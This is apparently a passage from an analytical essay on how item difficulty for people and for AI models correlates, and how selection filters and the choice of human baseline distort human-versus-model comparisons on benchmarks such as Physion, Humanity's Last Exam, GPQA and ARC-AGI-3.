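The ceiling explains only part of the low correlation for the medical exam. When over 90% of the 21 models solve an item, at most two fail it, so the order of such items is largely luck. Suppose their order were pure chance, but the remaining quarter of the items were also people's hardest quarter, in the same order. The rank correlation would still be about 0.58, far above the actual 0.13.

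On the four exams that Li, Chen and colleagues studied, many items are hard for people but trouble few models, while almost none are easy for people but trouble most models. Among the third of items that were easiest for people, the researchers counted those that fewer than half of the models solved. They found none on two of the exams, and only 0.4% and 1.3% on the other two.

Items that are hard for models are easier to find in tasks that involve pictures. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 models that accept images and text with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany. The six tasks included vocabulary, mathematics and mental rotation, in which the child chooses between a rotated copy of a shape and its mirror image. The software adapted to each child's level, so the children did not all see the same items. Tan and colleagues therefore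 used item response theory (IRT) to estimate how easy each item was for children, and compared this with how often a model answered it correctly in at least ten attempts.

Within each task, the correlations were mostly positive but small, and slightly higher for larger models. Among mathematics items, children found multiplication and fractions hard, while the models did worst at counting objects in a picture. Some tasks could not have produced a high correlation. All the models were close to chance on mental rotation, and two commercial models got every mathematics item in the comparison right, which left no variation to correlate. Children and models agreed more on the average difficulty of whole tasks, especially when the models were more capable, but still less than two random halves of the children agreed with each other.

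Other studies have found closer agreement. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analyzed 396 questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, adapted from the MMLU benchmark. People answered some of the questions alone, and GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B each attempted every question 50 times. Questions that were harder for people were also harder for the models. The correlation between a question's difficulty for people and a model's success on it was −0.40 for GPT-4o and −0.58 for Llama. Both models date from 2024, and difficulty for the weaker model, Llama, matched human difficulty more closely.

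Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, reports the highest correlation between human and model accuracy. Abductive reasoning means finding the best explanation for something. Each of the 160 items gave the beginning and end of a short story and asked which of two explanations fitted better. About 30 people and eight models answered each item. After controlling for text length, the share of people who answered an item correctly correlated at 0.67 with the share of models that did. People scored 48.7% on items that at least three-quarters of the models failed, and 84.6% on items that at least three-quarters of the models got right.

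Arthur argues that these shared errors are evidence against the models having memorised the answers, since memorisation should have produced near-perfect scores. The agreement may also arise because some items have doubtful answer keys. Volunteers wrote the explanations, and a filter kept the pairs that an older language model was worst at telling apart, which may have favoured ambiguous ones. If the official answer to an item is wrong, people and models will both get it wrong, which raises the correlation.

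Noise has the opposite effect. Let R_H and R_M be the reliabilities of the two difficulty measurements, meaning the share of the variation in each that reflects real differences between items. If the errors are independent, then

r_measured = r_true × √(R_H × R_M)

Noise in difficulty estimates lowers the measured correlation between human and model difficulty. Suppose the true correlation is 0.6, but only half the variation in measured human difficulty is real, compared with 90% for models. The measured correlation is then 0.6 × √0.45, or about 0.40. Riedl and Weidmann had only about five solo human answers per question, but they estimated the correlations within a statistical model that allows for this noise, so their figures should be higher than simple correlations of scores. Averaging over several models also reduces noise. Arthur got 0.67 with the average of eight models, but 0.53 with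 DeepSeek-R1 alone.

### Ratings and other substitutes for human difficulty

Many comparisons use no human answers. In *RIDE*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) wanted to rewrite mathematics questions so that models would fail them more often. To learn which questions models found hard, they gave 2,000 questions from the DeepMath dataset to 35 models and fitted the Rasch model to their answers. The resulting difficulties had a rank correlation of 0.34 with the dataset's difficulty levels. Using a simple error rate instead gave almost the same correlation.

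Li, Xu and colleagues call these levels human-rated. The levels follow a scale meant to reflect how hard competition problems are for people, but language models may have assigned them. The 0.34 may therefore partly reflect how models' results compare with another model's estimates of difficulty for people. Even if experts had assigned every level, the levels would be predictions about who will fail, not data from people who attempted the problems.

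Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, collected published results for more than 4,000 models on each of six benchmarks and used the Rasch model to estimate how hard each item was for the models. They approximated human difficulty with measures such as school grade, experts' ratings, the length of the question or answer, and the number of reasoning steps. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, most of these measures were uncorrelated or negatively correlated with model difficulty. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the correlations were positive but weak.

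The highest correlations between these substitutes for human difficulty and model difficulty were 0.56, for answer length on the MATH benchmark, and 0.49, for the number of reasoning steps on GSM8K. But the correlation was −0.08 for the number of steps on MATH and −0.28 for answer length on MMLU-Pro. Kordi and colleagues conclude that what is difficult for language models differs from what people consider hard. Their evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that these substitutes are poor guides to model difficulty. They also found that the substitutes do not consistently agree with one another, so most of them can't be good measures of human difficulty either. A question's school grade, for instance, reflects when schools teach the topic, not how many people get the question wrong.

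Model difficulty can be very stable. When Li, Xu and colleagues added five more models to their 35, the order of the questions by difficulty barely changed. Like Sun and colleagues' leave-one-out check, this result is not evidence about people. Li, Chen and colleagues also asked models to predict how hard students would find each exam question. The predictions correlated at only 0.28 on average with the real difficulties, and the models' predictions agreed more with one another than with the students' results.

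### Agreement within kinds of puzzle, disagreement between them

The overall correlation can also be low when agreement within each kind of item is close. Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026), in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, gave people and three recent models 100 puzzles from five families: arithmetic, mazes, placing rooks on a board, Minesweeper and Sudoku. In the arithmetic puzzles, the solver had to make 24 from four given numbers. Each puzzle had three to eight correct solutions.

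People and models both solved the puzzles reliably, so accuracy was a poor measure of difficulty. Wang and colleagues measured effort instead, using the median time people took to reach a correct answer and the median number of reasoning tokens models generated. Reasoning tokens are the small pieces of text that a model produces while it works on a problem.

Within a puzzle family, difficulty for people largely matched difficulty for models. The average correlations between people and each model were 0.59 to 0.72, about the same as those between models. But when Wang and colleagues pooled all 100 puzzles, the correlations between people and models became negative, from −0.51 to −0.32, while those between models stayed high, at 0.76 to 0.88. Arithmetic took people the longest, but every model used the fewest reasoning tokens on it. Mazes took the most tokens, yet people solved them faster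 than average.

A small calculation shows how the sign can flip. Take two families of equal size. Within each, human and model difficulty have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at 0.65. Now let the first family be harder than average for people by an amount d and easier than average for models by the same amount, and let the second family be the other way round. Across both families together, the correlation is

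r = (0.65 − d²) / (1 + d²)

With d = 0 this is still 0.65. It falls to zero when d is about 0.8 and to −0.39 when d is 1.3, close to what Wang and colleagues found. People and models agree as well within each family as before, but the differences between families now outweigh that agreement.

Response time and token count are only proxies for difficulty, and the comparison between families depends on them most. Response time includes reading the puzzle and entering the answer, which may take longer in some families than in others but should vary less within a family. Arthur also compared response times with token counts on the story items and found correlations of 0.20 to 0.55 for individual models. The two measures therefore tend to rise together on quite different material too, though less closely than within the puzzle families.

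Mixed content could explain some of the weak correlations on broad benchmarks. For example, Kordi and colleagues pooled MMLU-Pro's many subjects. But mixed content can't explain all the weak correlations, because those for the SAT's mathematics section and for single tasks in LEVANTE-bench were also modest.

### What happens when items are sorted by one side's results

The items that are hard for people are only partly the same as those that are hard for models. So if an evaluator sorts items into difficulty bands by people's results, a model will look comparatively good on the hard items, even if people and the model are equally good overall.

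Let h be the share of people who get an item right, and m the model's chance of getting it right. Suppose that h and m both average μ over the benchmark, have the same spread, and correlate at r. The slope of the best straight line for predicting m from h is r times the ratio of the two spreads, which is just r here. The line also passes through the two averages, so on items where people score h, the model scores on average

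m = μ + r(h − μ)

Some of what makes an item hard for people also makes it hard for the model, and some does not. Only the shared part lowers the model's score, so m falls only r times as far below the average as h does. The formula is exact if the relationship is a straight line, and otherwise an approximation. Subtracting h from both sides gives the model's lead:

m − h = (1 − r)(μ − h)

If r is below 1, the model outscores people on items where they score below their average and trails them on items where they score above it. With μ = 0.7 and r = 0.4, the model scores 0.7 + 0.4 × (0.4 − 0.7) = 0.58 on items where people score 0.40, and 0.80 on items where people score 0.95.

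If the evaluator sorts the same items by the model's results instead, h and m trade places in the formula.

| How the evaluator sorts the items | Band | People | Model | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By people's results | Hard | 0.40 | 0.58 | Model, by 18 points |
| | Easy | 0.95 | 0.80 | People, by 15 points |
| By the model's results | Hard | 0.58 | 0.40 | People, by 18 points |
| | Easy | 0.80 | 0.95 | Model, by 15 points |

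All four rows could come from one set of answers in which people and the model have the same overall score. People's success curve is flatter when difficulty is based on the model's results, and vice versa, so curves that cross for this reason are not evidence that either is better suited to hard problems in general.

The ranking reversal is still real, since the model would rank first on a benchmark made only of items that people tend to miss, and probably would again with new people. But "hard" would mean hard for people, so we would learn little from the result about problems that are hard for both.

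A fairer method is to sort the items by the average of h and m. The covariance between people's lead, h − m, and the sum h + m equals the variance of h minus the variance of m. If the two variances are equal, the covariance is zero and the sorting favors neither side. If people's lead still rises or falls steadily from band to band, one side's results vary more between items than the other's. This may reflect a real difference in slope, but noise can also increase the variance, so both sides need enough answers per item.

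Reversals can also occur when either people or the model are better overall. If people lead by d points on average, the model overtakes them on items where people score more than d / (1 − r) points below their own average. For a human lead of 10 points, this threshold is 17 points below the average if r is 0.4, and 30 points below if r is 0.67. The more closely people and the model agree about difficulty, the further below their average people must score before the model overtakes them.

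Arthur's results show that sorting items by a model's results can have a strong effect, even on items where people and models agree unusually well. People scored 78.8% overall, 82.5% on the items that DeepSeek-R1 got right, and 47.8% on those it got wrong. These figures imply that R1 answered about 89% of the items correctly, which put it about 10 points ahead of people. On the items R1 got wrong, its score is 0% by definition, so people lead by 48 points, even though they do no better than chance on these two-option items.

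Luck adds to the effect if evaluators use the same answers to sort the items and to score people. Suppose that all items are equally hard, and that every person and the model have a 70% chance on each. If five people answer each item, two or fewer of them will be right on about 16% of the items by chance. People's average score on these seemingly hard items is 36%, so the model leads by 34 points. Five new people would average 70% on the same items, the same as the model. Evaluators can remove this part of the effect by using half of the people's answers to sort the items and the other half to score people.

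### People and a video model on Physion

Physion, a benchmark of physical prediction, is a real example of both kinds of reversal, by difficulty and by content. Its items are short simulated videos in which objects roll, fall, collide or topple, and the test taker has to predict whether two marked objects will touch. In *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared existing answers from about 100 people per video with those of V-JEPA2, a model trained on unlabelled video. They left V-JEPA2 unchanged and trained a small classifier to turn its output into predictions. They repeated the training eight times from different random starting points.

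Over all 1,200 videos, people scored 74.2% and V-JEPA2 scored 73.2%. But the majority answer of the eight classifiers differed from that of the people on 26.4% of the videos, while the majority answers of two random halves of the people differed on only 4.8%. The difficulty of the videos for people and their difficulty for models correlated at 0.38. On videos that fewer than half of the people got right, people averaged 30.7% and V-JEPA2 averaged 50.4%.

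V-JEPA2 scored 20 points higher than people on these videos, but it was still close to the 50% expected from guessing between two possible answers. People did much worse than chance, which means that the videos systematically misled them. The model's lead is therefore not a sign of better physical reasoning, and Li, Zheng and colleagues also interpret it as a mismatch in difficulty.

The banding formula predicts an even larger lead. If the spreads are equal, V-JEPA2 should score 73.2 + 0.38 × (30.7 − 74.2), or about 57%, on these videos, which is 6 points above its actual score. Selecting videos that people tend to get wrong is therefore enough to explain its whole lead.

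The content of the videos also affects whether people or models score higher. Physion has eight scenarios with 150 videos each, so the scenarios count equally towards the overall score.

| Scenario | People | V-JEPA2 | V-JEPA2's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linking | 63.8% | 75.6% | +11.8 |
| Containment | 76.0% | 80.8% | +4.8 |
| Towers | 75.5% | 80.3% | +4.8 |
| Collision | 80.3% | 83.8% | +3.5 |
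| Drop | 74.0% | 69.7% | −4.3 |
| Cloth | 67.7% | 60.9% | −6.8 |
| Dominoes | 68.7% | 58.2% | −10.5 |
| Rolling and sliding | 87.7% | 75.9% | −11.8 |

Removing one scenario, rolling and sliding, reverses the order. People then average 72.3% and V-JEPA2 72.8%, so a human lead of about 1 point becomes a model lead of about 0.5. An evaluator could reasonably leave this scenario out, because Li, Zheng and colleagues warn that some of its videos are sensitive to how the software drew the scene. But both leads are too small to mean much, because V-JEPA2's score had a standard deviation of 0.95 points across the eight training runs.

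The reversal is clearer when the content changes more. V-JEPA2 leads people by 80.1% to 73.9% on the four scenarios at the top of the table, but people lead by 74.5% to 66.2% on the four at the bottom. People find the two halves almost equally hard, so checking only that two benchmarks are equally difficult for people would not reveal this reversal. Each half has 600 videos, so the standard error of each lead is about 2 points at most. Choosing the halves after seeing the results exaggerates both leads somewhat, but leads of 6 and 8 points are too large to be mostly luck.

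The human lead on the bottom four scenarios is also more general than V-JEPA2's lead on the top four. Li, Zheng and colleagues tested two other models, VideoMAEv2 and DINOv2, and both trailed people on all of the bottom four. On the top four, DINOv2, which processes each frame separately, trailed people on every scenario, and VideoMAEv2 clearly beat them only on linking, by 9 points. V-JEPA2's lead on these scenarios therefore does not extend to video models as a group.

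Li, Zheng and colleagues suggest that the models do well when the visible layout of the scene is enough to answer the question, and worse when they have to work out a chain of future events, as with falling dominoes. V-JEPA2 and people disagreed on 10.5% of the videos where the objects were already touching when the visible part ended, and on 26.8% of the rest. This fits the explanation, but the first group contained only about 38 videos, or 3.2% of the total. Disagreement did not clearly depend on how far ahead the test taker had to predict. People and the model disagreed most on the cloth videos, which required the shortest predictions.

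Li, Zheng and colleagues repeated the comparison on Physion++, whose videos depend on properties viewers can't see directly, such as mass, friction and elasticity. V-JEPA2 scored 70.4%, not far below its score on Physion, but its disagreement with people rose to 50.1%. On the videos about how easily objects deform, the ranking of people and the model also reversed. The procedure differed somewhat from the main study's, so the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable.

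## Benchmarks built from items that models or people fail

Researchers sorted the Physion videos after testing, but many benchmark builders sort items beforehand. They try candidate items on models or people and publish only those that produce the pattern of failures they want. Each such rule biases comparisons between humans and models in a predictable direction.

| Rule for keeping an item | Effect on comparisons |
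|---|---|
| Current models fail it | Lowers those models relative to people and, to some extent, relative to other models |
| People solve it | Raises people relative to models |
| Experts solve it and non-experts fail it | Raises experts and lowers non-experts relative to models |

### Bad luck and lasting weakness

Suppose a model has a 0.95 chance of success on half of the candidate items and a 0.65 chance on the rest, so it averages 0.80. A person has a 0.75 chance on every item, so the model leads by 5 points. The builders let the model try each item once and keep only the items it misses. It misses 5% of the easier half and 35% of the harder half. One item in five therefore survives, and seven out of eight survivors come from the harder half. On a fresh attempt at the survivors, the model's expected score is

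(1/8) × 0.95 + (7/8) × 0.65 ≈ 0.69

The person still scores 0.75 and now leads by 6 points, although nobody's ability has changed.

The model scored 0% on the retained items in the attempt used to select them. Much of that was bad luck, so its score rises to 69% on a retest. It stays below the earlier 80% because the benchmark now has too many items that are hard for the model, and repeating the test does not close this 11-point gap.

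More generally, let p be the model's chance on an item, with mean μ and variance V over all the candidates. An item survives with probability 1 − p, so the expected score on a fresh attempt is the mean of p(1 − p) divided by the mean of 1 − p, which simplifies to

μ − V / (1 − μ)

In the example, V is 0.0225, and 0.80 − 0.0225 / 0.20 gives 0.69 again. If the model had the same 0.80 chance on every item, V would be zero and its expected score on a retest would be the full 80%. The expected score also depends on the rule for selecting items. If the builders keep items that the model misses at least once in four attempts, it is 0.71. If they keep only items that the model misses four times in a row, it is 0.65, which is the model's chance on the harder half.

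The filter also lowers the scores of other test takers who tend to be weak on the same items as the filtering model. Their scores fall by C / (1 − μ), where C is the covariance across items between their chances of a correct answer and the model's. The person in the example loses nothing because their chance is the same on every item. If the person's chances instead varied as much as the model's but still averaged 0.75, the person would overtake the model only if the correlation between the two sets of chances were below about 0.56.

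This is also why a filter lowers later models' scores less than those of the models used to build it. Suppose a new model's chances of answering each item correctly have the same average and spread as the old model's, and the two sets of chances correlate at 0.5. The new model then scores 74% on the surviving items, compared with 69% for the old one on a retest, because it shares only some of the old model's weak spots. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) found a much larger difference on legal multiple-choice questions. Its filter was meant to remove questions that a model could answer from the options alone, and it ran until Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, got only 20.4% right with the question hidden. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, got 51.5% of the same items right, also with the questions hidden. GPT-5.6 is also a stronger model, so not all of that gap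 comes from the filter.

When a panel of models votes on which items to keep, each member has less influence. In *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, Li (2026) studied rules that keep an item if few enough members solve it. One member's vote matters only when the rest of the panel is exactly at the threshold. The item then stays if that member fails it and is removed if that member solves it, so a model's vote can never raise its own score on the answers it voted with. Li replayed such votes using stored results on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks. Taking part lowered a model's score by about 4.1 points in a panel of 8 and 0.4 points in a panel of 96.

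The same data give a rough idea of how much of the loss is luck. BigCodeBench has each task in two prompt formats. When panels of 8 voted with their answers in one format, members also lost 1.2 points on their answers in the other format, even though those answers were not used in the vote. So a little under a third of the loss reflects a lasting weakness at those tasks. The rest is luck or trouble with one format, and we can't separate the two with only one stored answer per task and format.

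### Humanity's First Exam

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) selected prompts for both model failure and human success. Their Google benchmark has 544 prompts on elementary tasks, such as counting how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families, each with an original "seed" prompt and three variants that change details such as names or layout.

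A seed qualified only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts. It also had to be simple to explain, solvable without expertise, and surprising for a leading model to fail. The variants also had to cause failures on a panel of seven models. This left 315 seeds. Four people tried each one with pen and paper but no calculator, search or copy-and-paste, and got 80.3% right. Kelly and colleagues then dropped 64 seeds that fewer than three of the four people had solved, and another 115 after a quality audit. Human accuracy on the remaining 136 seeds was 90.8%.

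Part of that 10-point rise is luck, because the same answers determined both which seeds were kept and how well people scored on them. Even if all 315 seeds had been equally hard for people, keeping those with at least three right answers would have raised the score from 80.3% to about 88%. The seeds did differ in difficulty, and a beta distribution of people's chances of answering correctly fits the counts well. Under that distribution, new people would score about 85% on the 136 seeds.

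| Model | Role in choosing seeds | Right on a single attempt | Right on all 16 attempts in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | None | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | None | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | None | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | None | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | None | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | On the panel | 84.5% | 51.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | On the panel | 83.6% | 43.6% |
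| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | On the panel | 64.7% | 18.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | On the panel | 60.0% | 24.6% |

On single attempts, the newest models beat people, even though both filters favoured people. The models on the panel used for filtering did not beat people, although GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro come close to the estimated 85% for new people. GPT-5.5 scored 11 to 13 points below the top five models, but its use in the filtering probably explains little of that gap. GPT-5.6 Sol, a slightly newer model that, like the top five, was not used in the filtering, scored 87.2%, less than 3 points above GPT-5.5.

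The last column is the benchmark's main measure. A model passes a family only if it answers each of the four prompts correctly all four times, and the top five models averaged 85.8%. The higher human score of 90.8% doesn't show that people do better on this measure, because nobody has tested them on it. If a person had an independent 90.8% chance of being right on each attempt, they would get all 16 right only 21% of the time. Their pass rate would probably be higher than that, because errors cluster on particular prompts. GPT-6.2 Astra would pass 70% of families if its errors were independent, but it passes 92.4%.

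The closest measure of human reliability is the share of final seeds that all four people solved, which was 63%. The top five models answered 94% to 98% of prompts correctly on all four attempts. These figures are only loosely comparable, because different people have different weak spots, while repeated attempts by one model share the same ones. But they don't support the idea that people are more reliable than the models on these tasks.

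Kelly and colleagues also found that people and models struggle with different categories. People did worst on mathematical and symbolic tasks (76% accuracy) and best on vision (84%). Models averaged 98% on mathematical and symbolic tasks but 83% on vision. Across 19 narrower categories, human and model accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.64.

The filter could have produced some of this negative correlation. A simple picture is enough to make a model fail where models are weak, but where they are strong, the writer has to make the task longer or more fiddly, which also makes it harder for people. Suppose people have an ability of 2 on the Rasch scale in both vision and text, while models have 1 in vision and 3 in text. If the filter admits only items that models have at most an 88% chance of getting right, the easiest vision item has a difficulty of −1 and the easiest text item has a difficulty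 of 1. People then have a 95% chance on the vision item and a 73% chance on the text item, despite being equally good at vision and text. Models would have an 88% chance on both items under a filter this exact, but a looser one, such as a rule that admits an item after a single failure, leaves them somewhat better at text, where people do worse, so the correlation turns negative.

Selection probably does not explain everything, though. Visual perception errors made up 73% of the models' wrong answers, and extra reasoning did little to remove them. Raising reasoning effort from low to high increased Gemini 4 Carbon's 16-attempt score by 42 points on mathematical and symbolic tasks but by only 3 on vision. Tan and colleagues found a similar contrast between people and models on mathematics items they gave to children, although those items did not come from a search for model failures.

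The correlation of −0.64 is also imprecise, since with only 19 categories its 95% interval runs from about −0.85 to −0.26. The human accuracies cover all 315 seeds, while the models' cover only the final 136. People and models probably differ in this direction on elementary tasks, but we can't assume the correlation would be the same size on unfiltered tasks.

### Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter filter on much harder material. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions in over a hundred subjects. Every model on a panel had to fail a question with an exact answer, while at most one could answer a multiple-choice question correctly, to allow for a lucky guess. The panel was GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, with o1-mini and o1-preview added for questions without images. The organisers logged over 70,000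 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that met this standard. After two rounds of expert review, the public exam had 2,500 questions.

So roughly four in five attempts were blocked because models answered too well, even though the contributors were trying to write hard questions. Phan and colleagues say that the low scores on the finished exam are "partially by design", and attribute the few correct answers to noise. When they retested the four main panel models, the scores were only 2.7% to 8.0%, whereas the model in the worked example rose from 0% to 69% on a retest. The panel models' small recovery suggests that most of the questions were beyond them or had faulty answer keys. Grok 2, which was not on the panel, scored 3.0%, so the difficulty was not limited to the panel.

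The filter could not keep later models' scores low for long, and Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that scores would pass 50% by the end of 2025. Scores were already rising with o3-mini, which got 13.4% on the text questions, compared with 7.8% for o1. Its absence from the filtering panel can't be the main reason for its higher score, because its lead was largest in mathematics and physics and it did worse than o1 in the humanities.

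Phan and colleagues describe the low scores as a gap between models and human experts. The selection guarantees such a gap, because for every question an expert knew the answer and hardly any of the panel models answered it correctly. The gap does not show that a person would outscore a model on the whole exam, since no expert covers a hundred subjects and the paper reports no human scores.

Selecting questions that models fail also selects questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that gives the right answer to such a question is marked wrong. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong keys and all of those passed the filter, they would make up about 16% of the 13,000 questions that remained. Reviewers can catch some of these, but the organisers did not expect them to verify a full solution if that would take more than five minutes. Even after later audits, Phan and colleagues estimate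 that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers, though an expert's disagreement does not prove that an answer is wrong. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts audited six physics benchmarks and found flaws in all six, including wrong reference solutions, ambiguous questions and grading mistakes. It concludes that these flaws made leading models look substantially weaker than they are.

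GPQA, a graduate-level science benchmark, uses people's answers to filter its questions. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises the procedure. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote 448 four-option questions. Other experts in the same field got 65% right, while skilled non-experts with unrestricted web access got 34%, spending an average of over 30 minutes per question. The Diamond subset keeps the 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

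The two checkers' score on Diamond is therefore 100% by definition, and new experts would do worse. If every expert had a 65% chance of answering each question correctly, two experts would both be right on 42% of the questions by luck alone, and a third would still score 65% on those. Non-experts' original answers look worse on Diamond than a retest would show, because those answers were also used to select the questions. A model will therefore look too weak compared with the checkers and too strong compared with the non-experts. But the selection rule does not favor or penalize any particular model, because no model took part in the selection.

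Requiring experts to solve a question also removes many bad answer keys. In *FindTheFlaws* (2025), new experts reviewed Diamond and marked 7 of its 198 questions (3.5%) as unreliable. That is much lower than the disagreement rate on Humanity's Last Exam, although the two checks were not identical. Humanity's First Exam has a similar safeguard, since at least three out of four people must solve a seed.

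### The debate over fairness

Researchers were debating failure filters well before these exams. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested an automatic filter called AFLite. It trains many simple classifiers on a model's internal representation of the items, then removes the items that most classifiers get right. The researchers applied AFLite to four language benchmarks, using 18 models as filters, and ranked all 18 on the remaining items.

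Stronger filtering models generally left items that were harder for all the models tested. On MNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and random guessing would score about 33%. Filtering also hurt the filtering model more than the others. When Phang and colleagues tested a model on items filtered with the same base model, its rank never rose, and for all but the weakest models it fell by several places.

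The other models' ranks also changed depending on which model did the filtering. Phang and colleagues offer two explanations. Filtered sets may be unreliable for comparing models, or the remaining items may be so hard that models are close to guessing and a few lucky answers can change a model's rank. Li's results on MMLU-Pro favour the second explanation for models unrelated to the filter. MMLU-Pro was built by removing questions from MMLU that more than half of eight models answered correctly, then reviewing the rest. On the MMLU questions that remained, much of the reordering was among systems scoring close to the 25% expected from guessing.

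Among 11,781 pairs of systems, Li found only 36 reversals too large to be explained by chance. In all 36, the system that fell behind was a descendant of Llama 2, a line of models that had cast four of the eight votes in the filter. A filter can therefore reverse rankings between models, but the clear cases involve close relatives of the models that voted. A large and varied panel of voting models should reduce this risk.

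A second complaint is that some of the items left after filtering may be subtle, but others may be ambiguous or mislabelled. Five people had labelled each MNLI item, and the stronger the filtering model, the less they agreed about the items that remained. People would also score lower on all of these items, so filtering for model failure does not guarantee that people will outscore models.

Benchmark builders can also ask people to write new items that fool a particular model. RoBERTa-Large was the target in two of the three rounds of ANLI, a benchmark of the same kind as MNLI. When Phang and colleagues trained and tested a new copy of RoBERTa-Large, it scored markedly below chance, while most other models scored at about chance. Bad luck can't explain a score below chance on a new test. The item writers had found lasting weaknesses, many of them specific to RoBERTa-Large.

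That result also supports the case for such filters, since their purpose is often to find weaknesses. One prompt in Humanity's First Exam caused failures in 15 of the 18 models tested, on 78 of 108 attempts, even though 16 of the models were released after data collection had ended. The other three prompts in its family caused only 11 failures in total. An ordinary sample of easy tasks would contain few prompts like this, and an average score would hide them.

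Filters also keep a benchmark informative. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue that an item separates the leading models best when its difficulty is close to their ability, so a fixed benchmark loses value as models improve. Their model is theoretical, but the Rasch formula gives the same result. In that formula, an item's information about ability is P(1 − P), where P is the chance of success. This is 0.25 when P is 50% and about 0.048 when P is 95%. Nineteen items at a model's own level are therefore as informative as 100 items that it has a 95% chance of getting right.

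Phang and colleagues still consider adversarial construction viable, as long as nobody judges a benchmark's difficulty by the score of the model that helped to build it. That seems right for comparing new models with one another. Comparing models with people takes a further step, because filtering items by failure changes the human lead even when the model is new. Builders could make that comparison fair by keeping a random sample of the items they discard. In the worked example, the model scores 83% on the four-fifths of items that are discarded and 69% on the fifth that are kept. Weighting the two scores by each group's share of the items gives 80% again, which restores the model's original 5-point lead.

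## How the human score is computed

Even with a fair set of items, the human score depends on whose answers are counted and how they are combined. The score may represent the average person, the median person, an expert, or a majority vote, or it may count an item as solved if at least one person solved it. Depending on these choices, the same model can rank above or below people on the same items.

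Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a contest in which eight teams of strong students and subject experts had 4.5 hours to solve 23 problems from FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics. o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, solved 22% of them, which was more than the average team (19%) but less than the teams combined (35%, counting every problem that at least one team solved). Epoch AI has doubts about both human figures, because no team had experts in all four advanced fields, which lowers the average, and because the combined score gives people up to eight tries at a problem and the model one.

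The contest was also harder than the full benchmark, with 70% research-level problems instead of 40%. Reweighting the results to match the full benchmark raises the average team's score to about 30% and gives o4-mini about 37%, so the model leads. Epoch AI suspects that the contest's easier problems were easier than others of the same level, which would inflate both reweighted scores. People would seem to lead if the team's 30% were compared with the 19% that o4-mini actually scored on the full benchmark, but the two scores are not comparable because only the team's would be inflated in this way.

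Scoring humans by majority vote changes the shape of their success curve. Suppose five people answer each item independently, all with the same chance of success.

| Human score | Hard items | Middling items | Easy items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Majority of the five | 6% | 50% | 94% |
| At least one of the five | 67% | 97% | Nearly 100% |

A model that scores 10%, 50% and 90% on these items trails the average person on the hard items and leads on the easy ones. Against the majority vote, the result is reversed. If one correct answer out of five is enough, people lead on all the items. Real answers are not independent, because people share misconceptions. On the Physion videos that fewer than half of the people got right, the average person scored 30.7%, but a majority vote would score 0%.

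### "Humans score 100%" on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 sets the human score at 100%, although no person or group has averaged that. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the benchmark, had 486 members of the public play candidate games, which it calls environments, at a test centre in San Francisco. About ten people tried each environment once, without instructions. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), an environment qualified only if at least two people completed all its levels. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the benchmark means that every environment met this requirement.

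ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for the 25 public environments. In its table, players won 145 of 342 plays, or 42%. The success rate ranges from 14% on the environment bp35 (2 of 14 players) to 100% on r11l (10 of 10). Several other human scores can be computed from the same table.

| What counts as the human score | Score |
|---|---|
| Environments that at least two players beat | 100% |
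| Average success rate, with equal weight for each environment | 45% |
| Share of all plays that ended in a win | 42% |
| Environments that more than half of their players beat | 24% |

The two middle figures differ because 54 of the 342 plays were on one environment, lp85, which only 28% of its players beat.

Even 42% may be slightly too high, because ARC Prize used these same plays to decide which environments to keep and left out sessions in which people rushed through with little effort. But players earned $5 for each environment they beat in a 90-minute session, which gave them a reason to abandon hard ones. Half of the failed attempts lasted less than six minutes.

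The two-player rule is a sensible way to check that a game is possible without training, so that nobody can blame a model's failure on an impossible task. It does not estimate how well an ordinary person would do.

### Counting actions

If a model finishes a level of ARC-AGI-3 in a actions and the human baseline is h actions, then

level score = (h / a)²

with a cap of 115%. A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more, with level 1 having a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. A model that finishes only the first four levels of a five-level game can therefore score at most 10/15, or 67%. The benchmark score is the average over all the games.

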